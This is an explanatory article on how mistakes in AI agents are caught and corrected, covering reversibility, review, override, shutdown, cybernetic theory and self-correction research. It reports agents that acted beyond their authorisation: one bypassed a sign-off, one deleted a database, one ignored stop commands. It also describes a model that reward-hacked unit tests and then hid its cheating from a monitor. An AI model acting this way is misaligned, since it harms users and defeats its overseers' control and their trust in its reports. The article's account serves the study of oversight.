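# Learning from mistakes in AI systems: self-correction, human review, override and emergency shutdown

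## What counts as a mistake, and the ways to correct one

Every automated system makes mistakes, and the people who run one need some way to notice them, limit the damage and keep them from happening again. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. It became more pressing around 2025, when companies began to deploy large numbers of AI systems that edit files, change databases and move money as well as write text for a person to read. Some theorists hold that correcting errors is central to intelligence. The people running these systems face the more practical question of who or what catches a given mistake, and how soon.

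An automated system is a machine or program that carries out all or part of a task without a person performing each step, such as a thermostat or a program that sorts loan applications. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending payments, as well as producing text. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe agents as software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, add that the actions serve goals a user has specified. This addition is useful for studying mistakes because an agent can only make a mistake if it is serving someone's goal.

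In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer returns a kettle and asks for her £80 back. The agent reads her message, looks up the order and pays the money to a different customer.

### Three kinds of mistake

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service. In the shop, the fault might be a search routine that matches customers by surname alone. The error is then the wrong account number in the agent's working record, and the failure is the payment to that account. Many errors never lead to a failure, and a check before the system acts can stop more of them from doing so.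 The paper also notes that a service can fail while meeting its specification exactly, if the specification describes the system's purpose badly.

It helps to distinguish three kinds of mistake that agents make. A wrong output fails at the task as the system understood it. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, a coding agent wrote an access check with inverted logic, which shut out legitimate users and let in everyone else. A right output to a misunderstood request is competent work towards a goal the person did not have. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing agent failures, distinguishes these misunderstandings from requests that lacked necessary information and from cases where the agent misread a tool's output. An unauthorised action goes beyond what the person allowed, however well the agent performs it. For example, when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap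 eggs, the agent successfully bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.

This last kind of mistake is easy to overlook if you measure only ability. The taxonomy of user complaints in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out plain incapacity, such as failing to solve a coding problem. It covers conduct instead: working outside the task, taking a consequential step without asking, and disabling a safety control to get past an obstacle.

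The refund could belong under any of these headings. If the agent confused two people with the same surname, it produced a wrong output. If the kettle was a gift, and the customer's "please refund the buyer" meant the friend who paid for it, an agent that took "the buyer" to mean the customer misunderstood the request. If the shop requires a clerk's approval before money goes to any card other than the original one, an agent that skipped the approval acted without authority, even if the money happened to reach the right person. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), which classifies failures in business software, has separate codes for a correct action on the wrong entity, a user who lacks authorisation and a required confirmation that nobody obtained. These distinctions matter because the mistakes have different remedies. Better matching can fix the confusion of names and a clarifying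 question can resolve the misunderstanding, but preventing a skipped approval requires a limit that the agent cannot bypass.

Authorisation also requires more than technical access. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions while fixing a bug, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours. The software allowed this, but the agent did not have the second person's agreement that the rules required.

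### What a correction has to do

Any correction involves noticing the error, deciding what to do about it, halting the system or repairing the damage, and preventing a repeat. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes most of this as a loop in which an overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors the effect. Preventing repeats belongs to a separate layer, which the paper calls systemic oversight. For example, a radiologist who corrects one patient's AI-written report is working in real time, while a designer who sees the same error across many patients and retrains the system is doing systemic oversight, meant to prevent the error in later reports.

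Each step in correcting a mistake can fail on its own. Among the 695 documented incidents that Wang and colleagues coded, 152 involved an error that nobody noticed before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the problem was visible but left no useful time to act. For example, a coding agent erased the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. In 42, somebody tried to stop the system or take over but did not regain control. The count was also 42 for incidents in which the people affected could get no effective repair. Some incidents count under more than one heading, and the collection includes only those that became public, so the figures show that all these failures happen but are weak evidence of how often.

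Deciding is harder than it looks, because it requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is available at that moment. A clerk who spots the wrong refund but has no access to the bank account can only telephone someone who does. A busy shop will tend to skip prevention, but getting the £80 back does not change the surname search.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

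Whether a mistake can be repaired depends on the action. *POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of further steps restores the initial state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly defines an action *a* as reversible if there exists an action *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ amounts to doing nothing. The same paper distinguishes the agent's accumulated information, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the world, which an operator can undo only in part. For example, if the agent has issued a refund, deleting the record from its memory does not recover the money.

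*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each. The examples come from the invented shop.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act freely | Looking up an order |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Editing an internal note |
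| Compensable | A known further step at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Booking a courier with a fixed cancellation fee |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Changing who can log in to an account |
| Irreversible | Nothing suffices | Never act alone | Emailing a customer's details to a stranger |

Under their test, full restoration is possible only if somebody recorded the earlier state completely, the agent (or whoever it acts for) can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An undo command does not guarantee any of these conditions. For example, restoring yesterday's copy of a file removes the agent's bad edit, but also removes whatever a colleague added this morning.

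Compensation falls short of restoration. In the refund example, paying a second £80 to the right customer gives her the money she was owed but leaves the shop £80 poorer. Recovering the first payment depends on the bank or on the honesty of the person who received it, so that payment would probably belong in the "hard to recover" class. *Task-State Governance* (2026) goes further and lists completed financial settlements as irreversible. If the agent also sent the stranger a confirmation with the customer's name and order on it, the bank cannot undo that disclosure.

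When an action can be undone, letting the agent proceed and fixing occasional mistakes usually takes less effort than having a person approve everything. Harm from an irreversible action has to be prevented beforehand, so *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it justifies before execution. Waghmare and Sufi warn, however, that even an action with a known remedy can do serious harm before the remedy takes effect.

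### False alarms and misses

A person or system checking for mistakes will sometimes flag something that was right (a false alarm) or let through something that was wrong (a miss). Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in.

Suppose the shop issues 1,000 refunds a day and five are addressed to the wrong person. A check on names holds back four of the five, along with 50 correct refunds. That is one miss and 50 false alarms, so a clerk reviewing the held refunds finds a real mistake in about one of every 14. Making the check less sensitive reduces the number of refunds to review but lets more wrong payments through. Only better evidence, such as comparing card numbers, reduces both false alarms and misses.

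Where to set the threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a given refund is wrong, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Holding the refund is worthwhile when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*, which is to say when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a needless delay costs £2 and a lost payment £80, the shop should hold any refund with more than about a 2.4 per cent chance of being wrong. If the bank will reverse a payment for £10, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. (The sum assumes that the clerk always spots the mistake, which is generous.)

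The same trade-off applies to escalation, the handing of a decision to a person. Mittal and colleagues report that their users complained about both under-escalation, when an agent takes a consequential step without asking, and over-escalation, when it asks although it should have carried on.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A clerk in the loop can stop a wrong refund before any money moves, but every customer has to wait, and a clerk who has approved 300 correct refunds may not read the next one closely. A clerk on the loop doesn't delay customers, but can stop a mistake only if it stays visible and stoppable for longer than the clerk takes to react, and nine seconds is probably too short.

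Feng and colleagues offer a finer scale of autonomy, which they define as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They regard autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences and feedback while it leads the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs credentials or wants a consequential action signed off. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and whose only control is an emergency off-switch. The approver resembles a human in the loop, though only for the actions that trigger a request. The observer has less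 power than most people on the loop, who can usually correct one action without stopping everything.

### Six ways to correct one refund

The wrong refund can meet a correction at six points.

- **Its own check.** Before paying, the agent compares the payee with the name and card on the order, and replaces the account number.
- **A question to a clerk.** Having found two customers with the same surname, the agent stops and asks which of them returned the kettle.
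- **A colleague's review.** A second clerk, or a separate model, reads the proposed payment against the returns record and sends it back.
- **An override.** A supervisor watching the payment queue blocks the transfer, or changes the payee, whatever the agent has decided.
- **A shutdown.** If wrong payments keep going out, a manager halts the agent altogether, which protects the remaining customers, recovers nothing already paid, and requires a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm.
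- **A later investigation.** Engineers trace the payment to the surname search and rewrite it, so that the next customer with a common name gets her own money.

These methods differ in speed, cost and how much they depend on the system they are meant to correct. The entries are rough judgements for this kind of shop.

| Means | Speed | Cost | Independence from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own check | Seconds | A little computing time | Low: the same model rereads its own work |
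| Question to a clerk | Minutes to hours | Clerk's time, customer's wait | Mixed: the clerk is independent, but the agent chooses when to ask |
| Colleague's review | Seconds for a model, longer for a person | Extra work on every refund reviewed | High if the reviewer opens the original order |
| Override | Immediate once somebody notices | Continuous watching | High if the supervisor sees more than the agent's own report |
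| Shutdown | Seconds, if the switch works | Good refunds stop too | High if the switch bypasses the agent |
| Investigation | Days or weeks | Engineers' time | High if reliable records survive |

Most of the entries in the last column are conditional, and a shop can lose the independence it relies on without noticing. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary, with the wrong account number in it, has no better evidence than the agent had. A stop command sent through the same chat window as ordinary instructions works only if the agent obeys it. Wang and colleagues describe a user whose agent was deleting her email and ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone. She went to her computer and terminated the process, but by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

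## The claim that intelligence depends on correcting errors

Each of the six ways to correct a refund relies on someone or something telling a bad result from a good one and acting on the difference. Several twentieth-century thinkers argued that this ability is central to intelligence. If they were right, we might hope that more intelligent systems would need less correction by people. But they meant different things by the claim, and some versions are more convincing than others.

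### Turing on infallible machines

The most frequently quoted remark comes from Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science. In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, given in February 1947, he told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He was answering an objection from mathematical logic. Logicians had proved that no machine can correctly sort every formula of certain systems into the provable and the unprovable, so a machine that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give none. The objection was that a human mathematician would search for new methods of proof and eventually reach a decision. Turing replied that mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods, and that we forgive them for it. If we allow the machine occasional wrong answers too, the theorems no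 longer show that it must do worse than a person.

Turing had made a similar point about chess a year earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* quotes his suggestion that a machine might display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". His 1948 report on intelligent machinery illustrates this better with the young Carl Friedrich Gauss adding up lists of numbers at school. Gauss notices that the numbers rise in equal steps and uses a shortcut, which is quick but gives him the wrong sum when a list has one irregular number, 112 where the pattern requires 111. Less intelligent children, who add the numbers one at a time, would probably have got it right.

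This argument shows that intelligence needs some tolerance of error, but not that intelligence consists of correcting errors. Making mistakes doesn't by itself make a machine more intelligent. Turing's account of correction comes from his writing on learning. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and he thought it would need contact with human beings so that it could adapt to their standards. The 1948 report describes networks of simple artificial neurons that start with random connections, which an outside trainer then switches on or off.

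### Wiener on feedback

During the Second World War, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener worked with Julian Bigelow on a gunnery device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project did not succeed, but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) describes feedback as using the difference between an intended pattern of motion and the actual motion as a new input, which brings the motion closer to the pattern. When someone picks up a pencil, the nervous system continuously receives information about how far the hand still has to go, and the movement reduces that distance without the person consciously commanding each muscle. Patients who have lost the sense of where their limbs are cannot pick up the pencil unless sight or another sense supplies this information.

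The two men had already turned this into a general thesis with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposes that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal that restrain a movement which would otherwise go past it. The paper allows for awkward cases, such as a snake that strikes at a frog too quickly for anything it sees on the way to alter the strike. In that case, the signals from the goal must come before the movement starts. The thesis is about purpose, which is more modest than intelligence, and a torpedo that seeks its target counts as purposeful under the paper's definition.

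### Ashby's aphorism and Clark's use of it

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and another founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made the boldest version of this claim. He wrote, "The whole function of the brain is summed up in: error-correction". People often quote this as if it were a finding.

The sentence appears without a date or an argument in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive's *Aphorisms*. That list comes mainly from a card index Ashby kept of his own sayings, with some additions from his students. The Cybernetics Society reports that about 50 of the sayings first appeared in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, a collection Roger Conant edited in 1981, nine years after Ashby's death. The book's contents page, reproduced by the archive, lists "Ashby Says" among his unpublished classroom handouts. The sentence therefore looks more like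 a teaching slogan than a conclusion he defended in print.

Other cards complicate the claim. One describes the error-controlled servo-mechanism (a device that acts only on the gap between actual and desired states) as "a brain without eyes", because it can respond only after something has started to go wrong. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby added that if a regulator learns about disturbances only through the errors they cause, then the better it suppresses errors, the less information it receives. It can never be perfect, because without errors it would have no information to act on. An animal that sees the disturbance coming can do better, and Ashby plainly thought that brains do this.

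Andy Clark, a philosopher of mind, later took up the aphorism in support of predictive processing. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. Higher levels predict the activity of lower ones, and any mismatch travels back up and alters the higher-level model. If you lift an empty milk carton that you believe is full, your arm shoots up, and the mismatch corrects your belief. The brain can also reduce a mismatch by acting, such as by turning the head to get a better view. It gives more weight to signals it estimates to be reliable, so a faint shape in thick fog does less to change what you believe.

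Wiener used "error" to mean the gap between what happened and what the agent was aiming at, whereas Clark uses it to mean the gap between what happened and what the brain expected. Someone who correctly predicts that a bad tooth will hurt has made no prediction error, but the tooth still needs treatment. In *A nice surprise?*, Clark discusses a related puzzle: people often seek out surprising experiences and find some entirely expected ones unpleasant. If brains only reduced prediction error, people should be content in a dark, silent room. Defenders of the theory usually reply that a living body also "expects" food and warmth, so staying in the room soon produces prediction errors too. That answers the puzzle, but it stretches "error" to cover any unmet need, which makes the theory harder to test.

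### Popper, Deutsch and Minsky

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, applied a similar idea to knowledge. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he argued that no number of observations can prove a general theory, although a single counterexample can refute one. Science therefore grows when people propose bold theories and then try hard to refute them. *Objective Knowledge* (1972) describes a cycle in which a problem leads to a tentative theory, criticism removes some of its errors, and a new problem emerges. Popper thought that an amoeba and Einstein both proceed by trial and error, but that Einstein, unlike the amoeba, looked for his errors.

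The physicist David Deutsch develops this idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), adding that criticism only works on explanations that are hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter as the result of a goddess's grief, and a storyteller who learned that Australia has its summer in January could change the story to fit. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains the seasons, but nobody can adjust that explanation to fit whatever weather they observe. Popper and Deutsch see criticism as only half of the process, because someone has to come up with a theory before anyone can find its errors.

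Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in *Negative Expertise* (1994) that much of an expert's competence consists of knowing what not to do. *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes two ways a person might apply what they have learned from their errors. A "suppressor" blocks an action after the bad idea has occurred, whereas a "censor" detects the state of mind that usually leads to the idea and diverts it earlier. An experienced clerk, for example, never considers emailing the whole customer list to a stranger. This knowledge is hard to observe, because you can watch a good chess player for years without seeing the moves she has learned to ignore. It may also be hard to learn by copying experts.

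### The delta rule

None of this says how an error actually changes a learner. The simplest answer is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960:

change in weight = learning rate × error × input

A weight is an adjustable number that determines how strongly an input affects the output. The error is the target minus the output. It is the error signal here, meaning the information about how far a result was from what was wanted. The learning rate sets the size of the correction.

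A learner with one weight, 0.5, and one input, 2, outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the target is 3, the error is 2.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight changes by 0.1 × 2.0 × 2 = 0.4 and becomes 0.9. The output is now 1.8 and the error is 1.2. A second correction adds 0.24 to the weight, and the error drops to 0.72. If the learning rate is 0.6 instead, the first correction adds 2.4, which takes the weight to 2.9 and the output to 5.8, past the target. The next correction overshoots by even more in the other direction.

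| Corrections made | Error at rate 0.1 | Error at rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −2.8 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 0.43 | −5.49 |

Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − (rate × input²). In the first column that factor is 0.6 and in the second it is −1.4. The error shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which for an input of 2 means a rate between 0 and 0.5. A rate of 0.25 would remove the whole error in one step, but if the targets contain random noise, the learner will then fit its latest example perfectly and lose much of what earlier examples taught it. The safe range depends on the input. If the input rises to 4, a rate of 0.25 triples the error at every step.

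Engineers and physiologists knew about this danger well before 1960. Wiener thought too much feedback could be as serious a handicap as too little. He describes a ship's steering gear that corrects the rudder too abruptly, so it swings further each way until the mechanism breaks down. He and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness had a similar effect on people, and Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a patient with this tremor carrying a glass of water to his mouth. His hand swings wider and wider as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

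### Many layers and delayed results

An error is easy to trace when a model has only one weight, but a modern neural network can have billions of weights in many layers, and most of them affect the output only through other weights. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The network computes its output. The training program then compares the output with the target and works backwards, passing each layer a share of the error in proportion to the weights that connect it to the layer above.

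Suppose a network multiplies an input of 2 by a first weight of 1 and then by a second weight of 0.5. The middle value is 2 and the output is 1, so with a target of 3 the error is again 2. At a rate of 0.1, the second weight changes by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4. The middle value's share of the error is 2 × 0.5 = 1, because the second weight halves the middle value, so the first weight changes by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. The new weights are 1.2 and 0.9, and the error falls to 0.84. Real networks also apply a non-linear function between layers, so the calculation also multiplies by that function's slope. Developers train language models in the same general way. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the error depends on how much probability it gave to the piece that came next.

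All this assumes that somebody can supply a target for each output. In chess, a player may not learn whether her tenth move was good until the game ends. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, often deals with such delays by comparing successive predictions. The temporal-difference error, which Richard Sutton analysed in 1988, is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the predicted future reward from the current situation, r is any reward received on moving to the next situation s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, and after one more exchange of moves estimates it at 0.8. With no reward yet and γ set to 1, the error is 0.3. At a learning rate of 0.1 the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.53, long before anyone has won. The weakness is that the later estimate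 might be wrong, in which case the error teaches the program to be wrong earlier.

Some evidence suggests that brains do something similar. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the temporal-difference error with recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired in response to the signal instead, and their activity dipped if the juice failed to arrive. This supports the idea that some of the brain's learning depends on error signals, but Ashby's aphorism is about the brain's whole function.

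### Thermostats correct errors too

A thermostat corrects errors by switching the heating on or off when a room's temperature differs from the set temperature, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

The usual reply is that a thermostat corrects the room's temperature but not its own faults. One wired backwards will keep heating a hot room until somebody intervenes. Ashby built a machine, the Homeostat, that could cope with this sort of change. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes the 1947 machine as four connected units that searched for a pattern of electrical currents in which the whole would resist outside disturbances. When one arrangement failed, the machine changed its own settings at random until it found another that held steady.

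Yet the Homeostat was not very intelligent either, and neither is a one-weight learner applying the delta rule. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, written at IBM, is a harder case. It scored possible moves by considerations such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then adjusted the weight of each consideration based on games won and lost. Wiener reports, in the preface to his 1961 edition, that after 10 to 20 hours of learning it could beat its programmer. But it learned only by reweighting considerations that people had chosen for it, and it could not have taken up another game. On this reply, therefore, a system is more intelligent if it can detect more kinds of error and change more of itself in response, but correcting errors is not enough by itself to make it intelligent.

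### When the error signal is wrong

Suppose somebody types the target in the earlier example as 4 when it should be 3. The delta rule will move the weight towards 2, where the measured error is zero but the output is 1 too high. Nothing in the calculation will reveal the mistake, and a better learning rule would only reach the same wrong weight sooner.

In reinforcement learning, this kind of failure is called reward hacking, which means that a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They were training a model to write code and rewarded it for passing unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code behaves as it should. A flaw in the set-up let the model collect the reward by making the program quit before all the tests had run. Training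 then reinforced the trick, and the model began to use it on many different problems. The learning process had worked as designed, but the reward no longer measured what the researchers cared about.

People can correct a faulty error signal, but the learner may satisfy the corrected signal in the wrong way too. The researchers noticed the problem, and a second model that read the first one's written reasoning caught much of the cheating. They then made the second model's verdict part of the reward. With enough training, the first model still cheated but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. People therefore also need evidence about the learner's work that the learner has not been trained to produce. Turing's hope that a machine would adapt to human standards depends on the error signal conveying those standards accurately.

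### Errors that leave nothing to learn from

The delta rule needed several errors to get close to its target. If the first error had destroyed the learner, it could not have tried again. An error can also spare the learner but ruin what it was working on, as when the coding agent erased PocketOS's database and backups. Handling the next database better would not have restored that one. Another card in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive reads "All wisdom is wisdom after the event", but after some events nobody can benefit from what was learned.

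Popper answered this by observing that an animal that acts on a false belief may die of it, but people can put their beliefs into words and let their theories die in their place. An engineer who tests a bridge design on a computer can watch it collapse without hurting anyone. Learners can also benefit from other people's disasters and from near misses. Evolution corrects errors through deaths, a process that resembles learning but doesn't help the animals that die.

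Trial and error is a good method only after someone has made the errors survivable. Rehearsing in a simulation helps only as far as the simulation resembles the real thing. A bridge that a strong crosswind could bring down will pass a simulation that omits strong crosswinds. When nobody has thought of a danger, the learner and its teachers have no error to study, so they have to rely on general precautions such as backups, limits on what a system can affect, and small trials before large ones.

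### Having enough responses

Detecting an error is of little use to a system that cannot correct it. A thermostat connected only to a heater can detect that a room is too hot but cannot cool it. Ashby stated the general principle as the law of requisite variety. The Cybernetics Society quotes him as saying "only variety can destroy variety", where variety means the number of distinct possibilities.

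Suppose a regulator faces *D* possible disturbances and has *R* possible responses, and that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. However well it chooses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With eight disturbances and two responses, it must use the same response for at least four disturbances, so at least four outcomes remain possible. To get the same good outcome every time, it needs eight responses. In the refund shop, a supervisor who can only approve or reject a payment cannot correct a wrong amount, redirect the money or split a refund between two cards, even if she sees exactly what is wrong.

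There are ways round this limit on what a simple corrector can control. A learner can acquire new responses. The shop can also reduce the variety of disturbances, for instance by letting the agent handle only refunds under £100 to the original card. The condition about different outcomes often fails in practice, since one response may be good enough for many disturbances. For example, switching the agent off stops a wrong payment whatever caused it. A crude response like this can keep a system from doing harm, but it cannot make the system do its job.

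### What follows for intelligence and for outside correction

A thermostat corrects errors but isn't intelligent, so error correction is not sufficient for intelligence. Reward hacking shows that even a capable learner can become very good at the wrong thing. Whether error correction is necessary depends on whether we mean having intelligence or acquiring it.

A system can perform intelligently without learning while it performs. Developers usually release language models with fixed weights, so an ordinary correction from a user does not change them, although a model may still fix some mistakes within a task. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a more extreme case, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. It could hold a good conversation without correcting any errors. Block thought the intelligence belonged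 to the programmers, who would have had to tell sensible replies from silly ones when they built the table, just as natural selection had to weed out snakes that struck badly. Without such a history, good performance would be a matter of luck. Error correction is therefore probably necessary to acquire intelligence in a world that nobody fully understands in advance, and to keep it when that world changes, even if a finished system can manage without it for a while.

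This conclusion gives no reason to think that a system which learns from its errors can do all its own correcting. The delta rule reduces the gap between a learner's results and a target, but it has no step that compares the target with what people want. A more sophisticated system might include such a step, but it would need a standard for judging the target, and that standard could also be wrong. Ashby wrote on his card about self-repair, "The fault cannot be in the part responsible for the repair." A system can use its working parts to repair its broken ones, but if the part that judges results is faulty, evidence of the fault has to come from somewhere else. Human intelligence also depends on outsiders. Popper thought science worked because scientists criticise one another's theories, and he did not expect them to be impartial about their own.

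Outsiders also make mistakes, and a supervisor who overcorrects can make a system swing back and forth, like Wiener's rudder. But outsiders can look at evidence the learner lacks or has misread, and they can change a target the learner treats as fixed. Deutsch suggests in *The Beginning of Infinity* that the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes may underlie every other moral duty. Even if that claim is too strong, the duty matters for a learning system. If the system or the people running it shut out correction from outside, any mistakes then in its targets would remain, and further learning would only make the system better at pursuing the wrong targets.

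## How AI models find and fix their own errors while working

Self-correction is when a model finds and fixes an error in its own work during a task. A language model can do this even with fixed weights, because the text it has already written becomes part of the input for what it writes next. If it has written "7 × 8 = 54", it can continue with "that should be 56" and use the correct figure in the rest of the answer. In the refund shop example, the self-correction was the agent's own check before paying.

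### Detecting, locating and repairing

To correct an error, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and produce a better one. Li (2026) tried to measure these abilities separately in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Three older models each attempted 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, and between them gave 346 wrong answers. Each model then judged whether its wrong solutions were correct and tried to fix them. It also tried to fix them using its own attempt to locate the faulty step as a hint, and by checking and solving again over several rounds.

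| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 94% | 66% | 70% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Share of wrong answers detected | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Share repaired without a hint | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Share repaired with a hint | 27% | 15% | 13% |
| Share repaired within three rounds | 20% | 68% | 61% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired more errors than it detected, probably because a model asked to check its work may just solve the problem again and get a different answer. GPT-3.5's high detection rate may mean little, since the test used only wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. The hints made the two weaker models worse, perhaps by pointing to the wrong step. (Li's abstract reports that they hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat went from five repairs to eight.)

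The strongest model repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors. They rarely make arithmetic mistakes, so their remaining errors are misread questions and faulty plans, which are harder to fix by checking each line. Consistent with this, calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

The numbers are too small to support this explanation. DeepSeek-Chat repaired 5 of 30 errors, and three more repairs would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The models also classified their own errors, which requires locating them, and the hint results cast doubt on whether they can. Even if the labels are right, misreadings and faulty logic made up 63% of Claude 3 Haiku's errors and 38% of GPT-3.5's, so under this explanation Claude should have repaired fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but it repaired slightly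 more.

A simpler explanation is a selection effect. A strong model solves most of the problems it can on the first attempt, so it is likely to fail again on the ones left over. A fairer test would give every model the same wrong solutions and compare repair rates for each type of error. The result doesn't justify choosing a weaker model, because after one unaided attempt at repair, DeepSeek-Chat still had 25 wrong answers and GPT-3.5 had 123.

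### The same error in someone else's words

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it knows the answer but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these cases by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. A model that corrects the 3 in the user's message but not in its own reply evidently had the knowledge it needed.

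Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

For example, on school maths problems with planted errors, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was about 33% (1 − 0.655/0.974). The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

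Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Retraining one small model on 5,306 examples that included mistakes and their corrections reduced it by 76.0%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. Developers mostly train chat models on polished answers. In the ordinary collections Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction, while the typical example in collections written by reasoning models contained dozens.

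An agent's working record labels each item by source, such as the agent's own thoughts, a user's message or a tool's result. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) copied a wrong claim exactly from an agent's thoughts into a message with a different label. In 10 of 12 experiments, this made the model significantly more likely to explicitly reject the claim, with increases of 23 to 93 percentage points under the most effective label. Often the model had already worked out the right final answer without mentioning the error, so relabelling exposed mistakes more than it improved answers. Exposing them still matters if another person or program later relies on the record. However, a single instruction to trust the claim without checking removed the models' resistance to it.

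The 64.5% figure does not measure how often models miss their own errors in ordinary use. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had actually made but presented them as a user's, the models fixed only about 4 to 11%. Some of the rest were probably errors the models did not know how to fix, no matter who appeared to have made them.

### What reasoning models changed

The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported improvements, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. When the researchers did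 the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers to problems that a program can check. A correct answer earns the same reward even if the model made and fixed a mistake along the way, so training can reinforce the habit of going back to fix mistakes. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to train a model to do this more explicitly, by marking a step as wrong and then writing a replacement.

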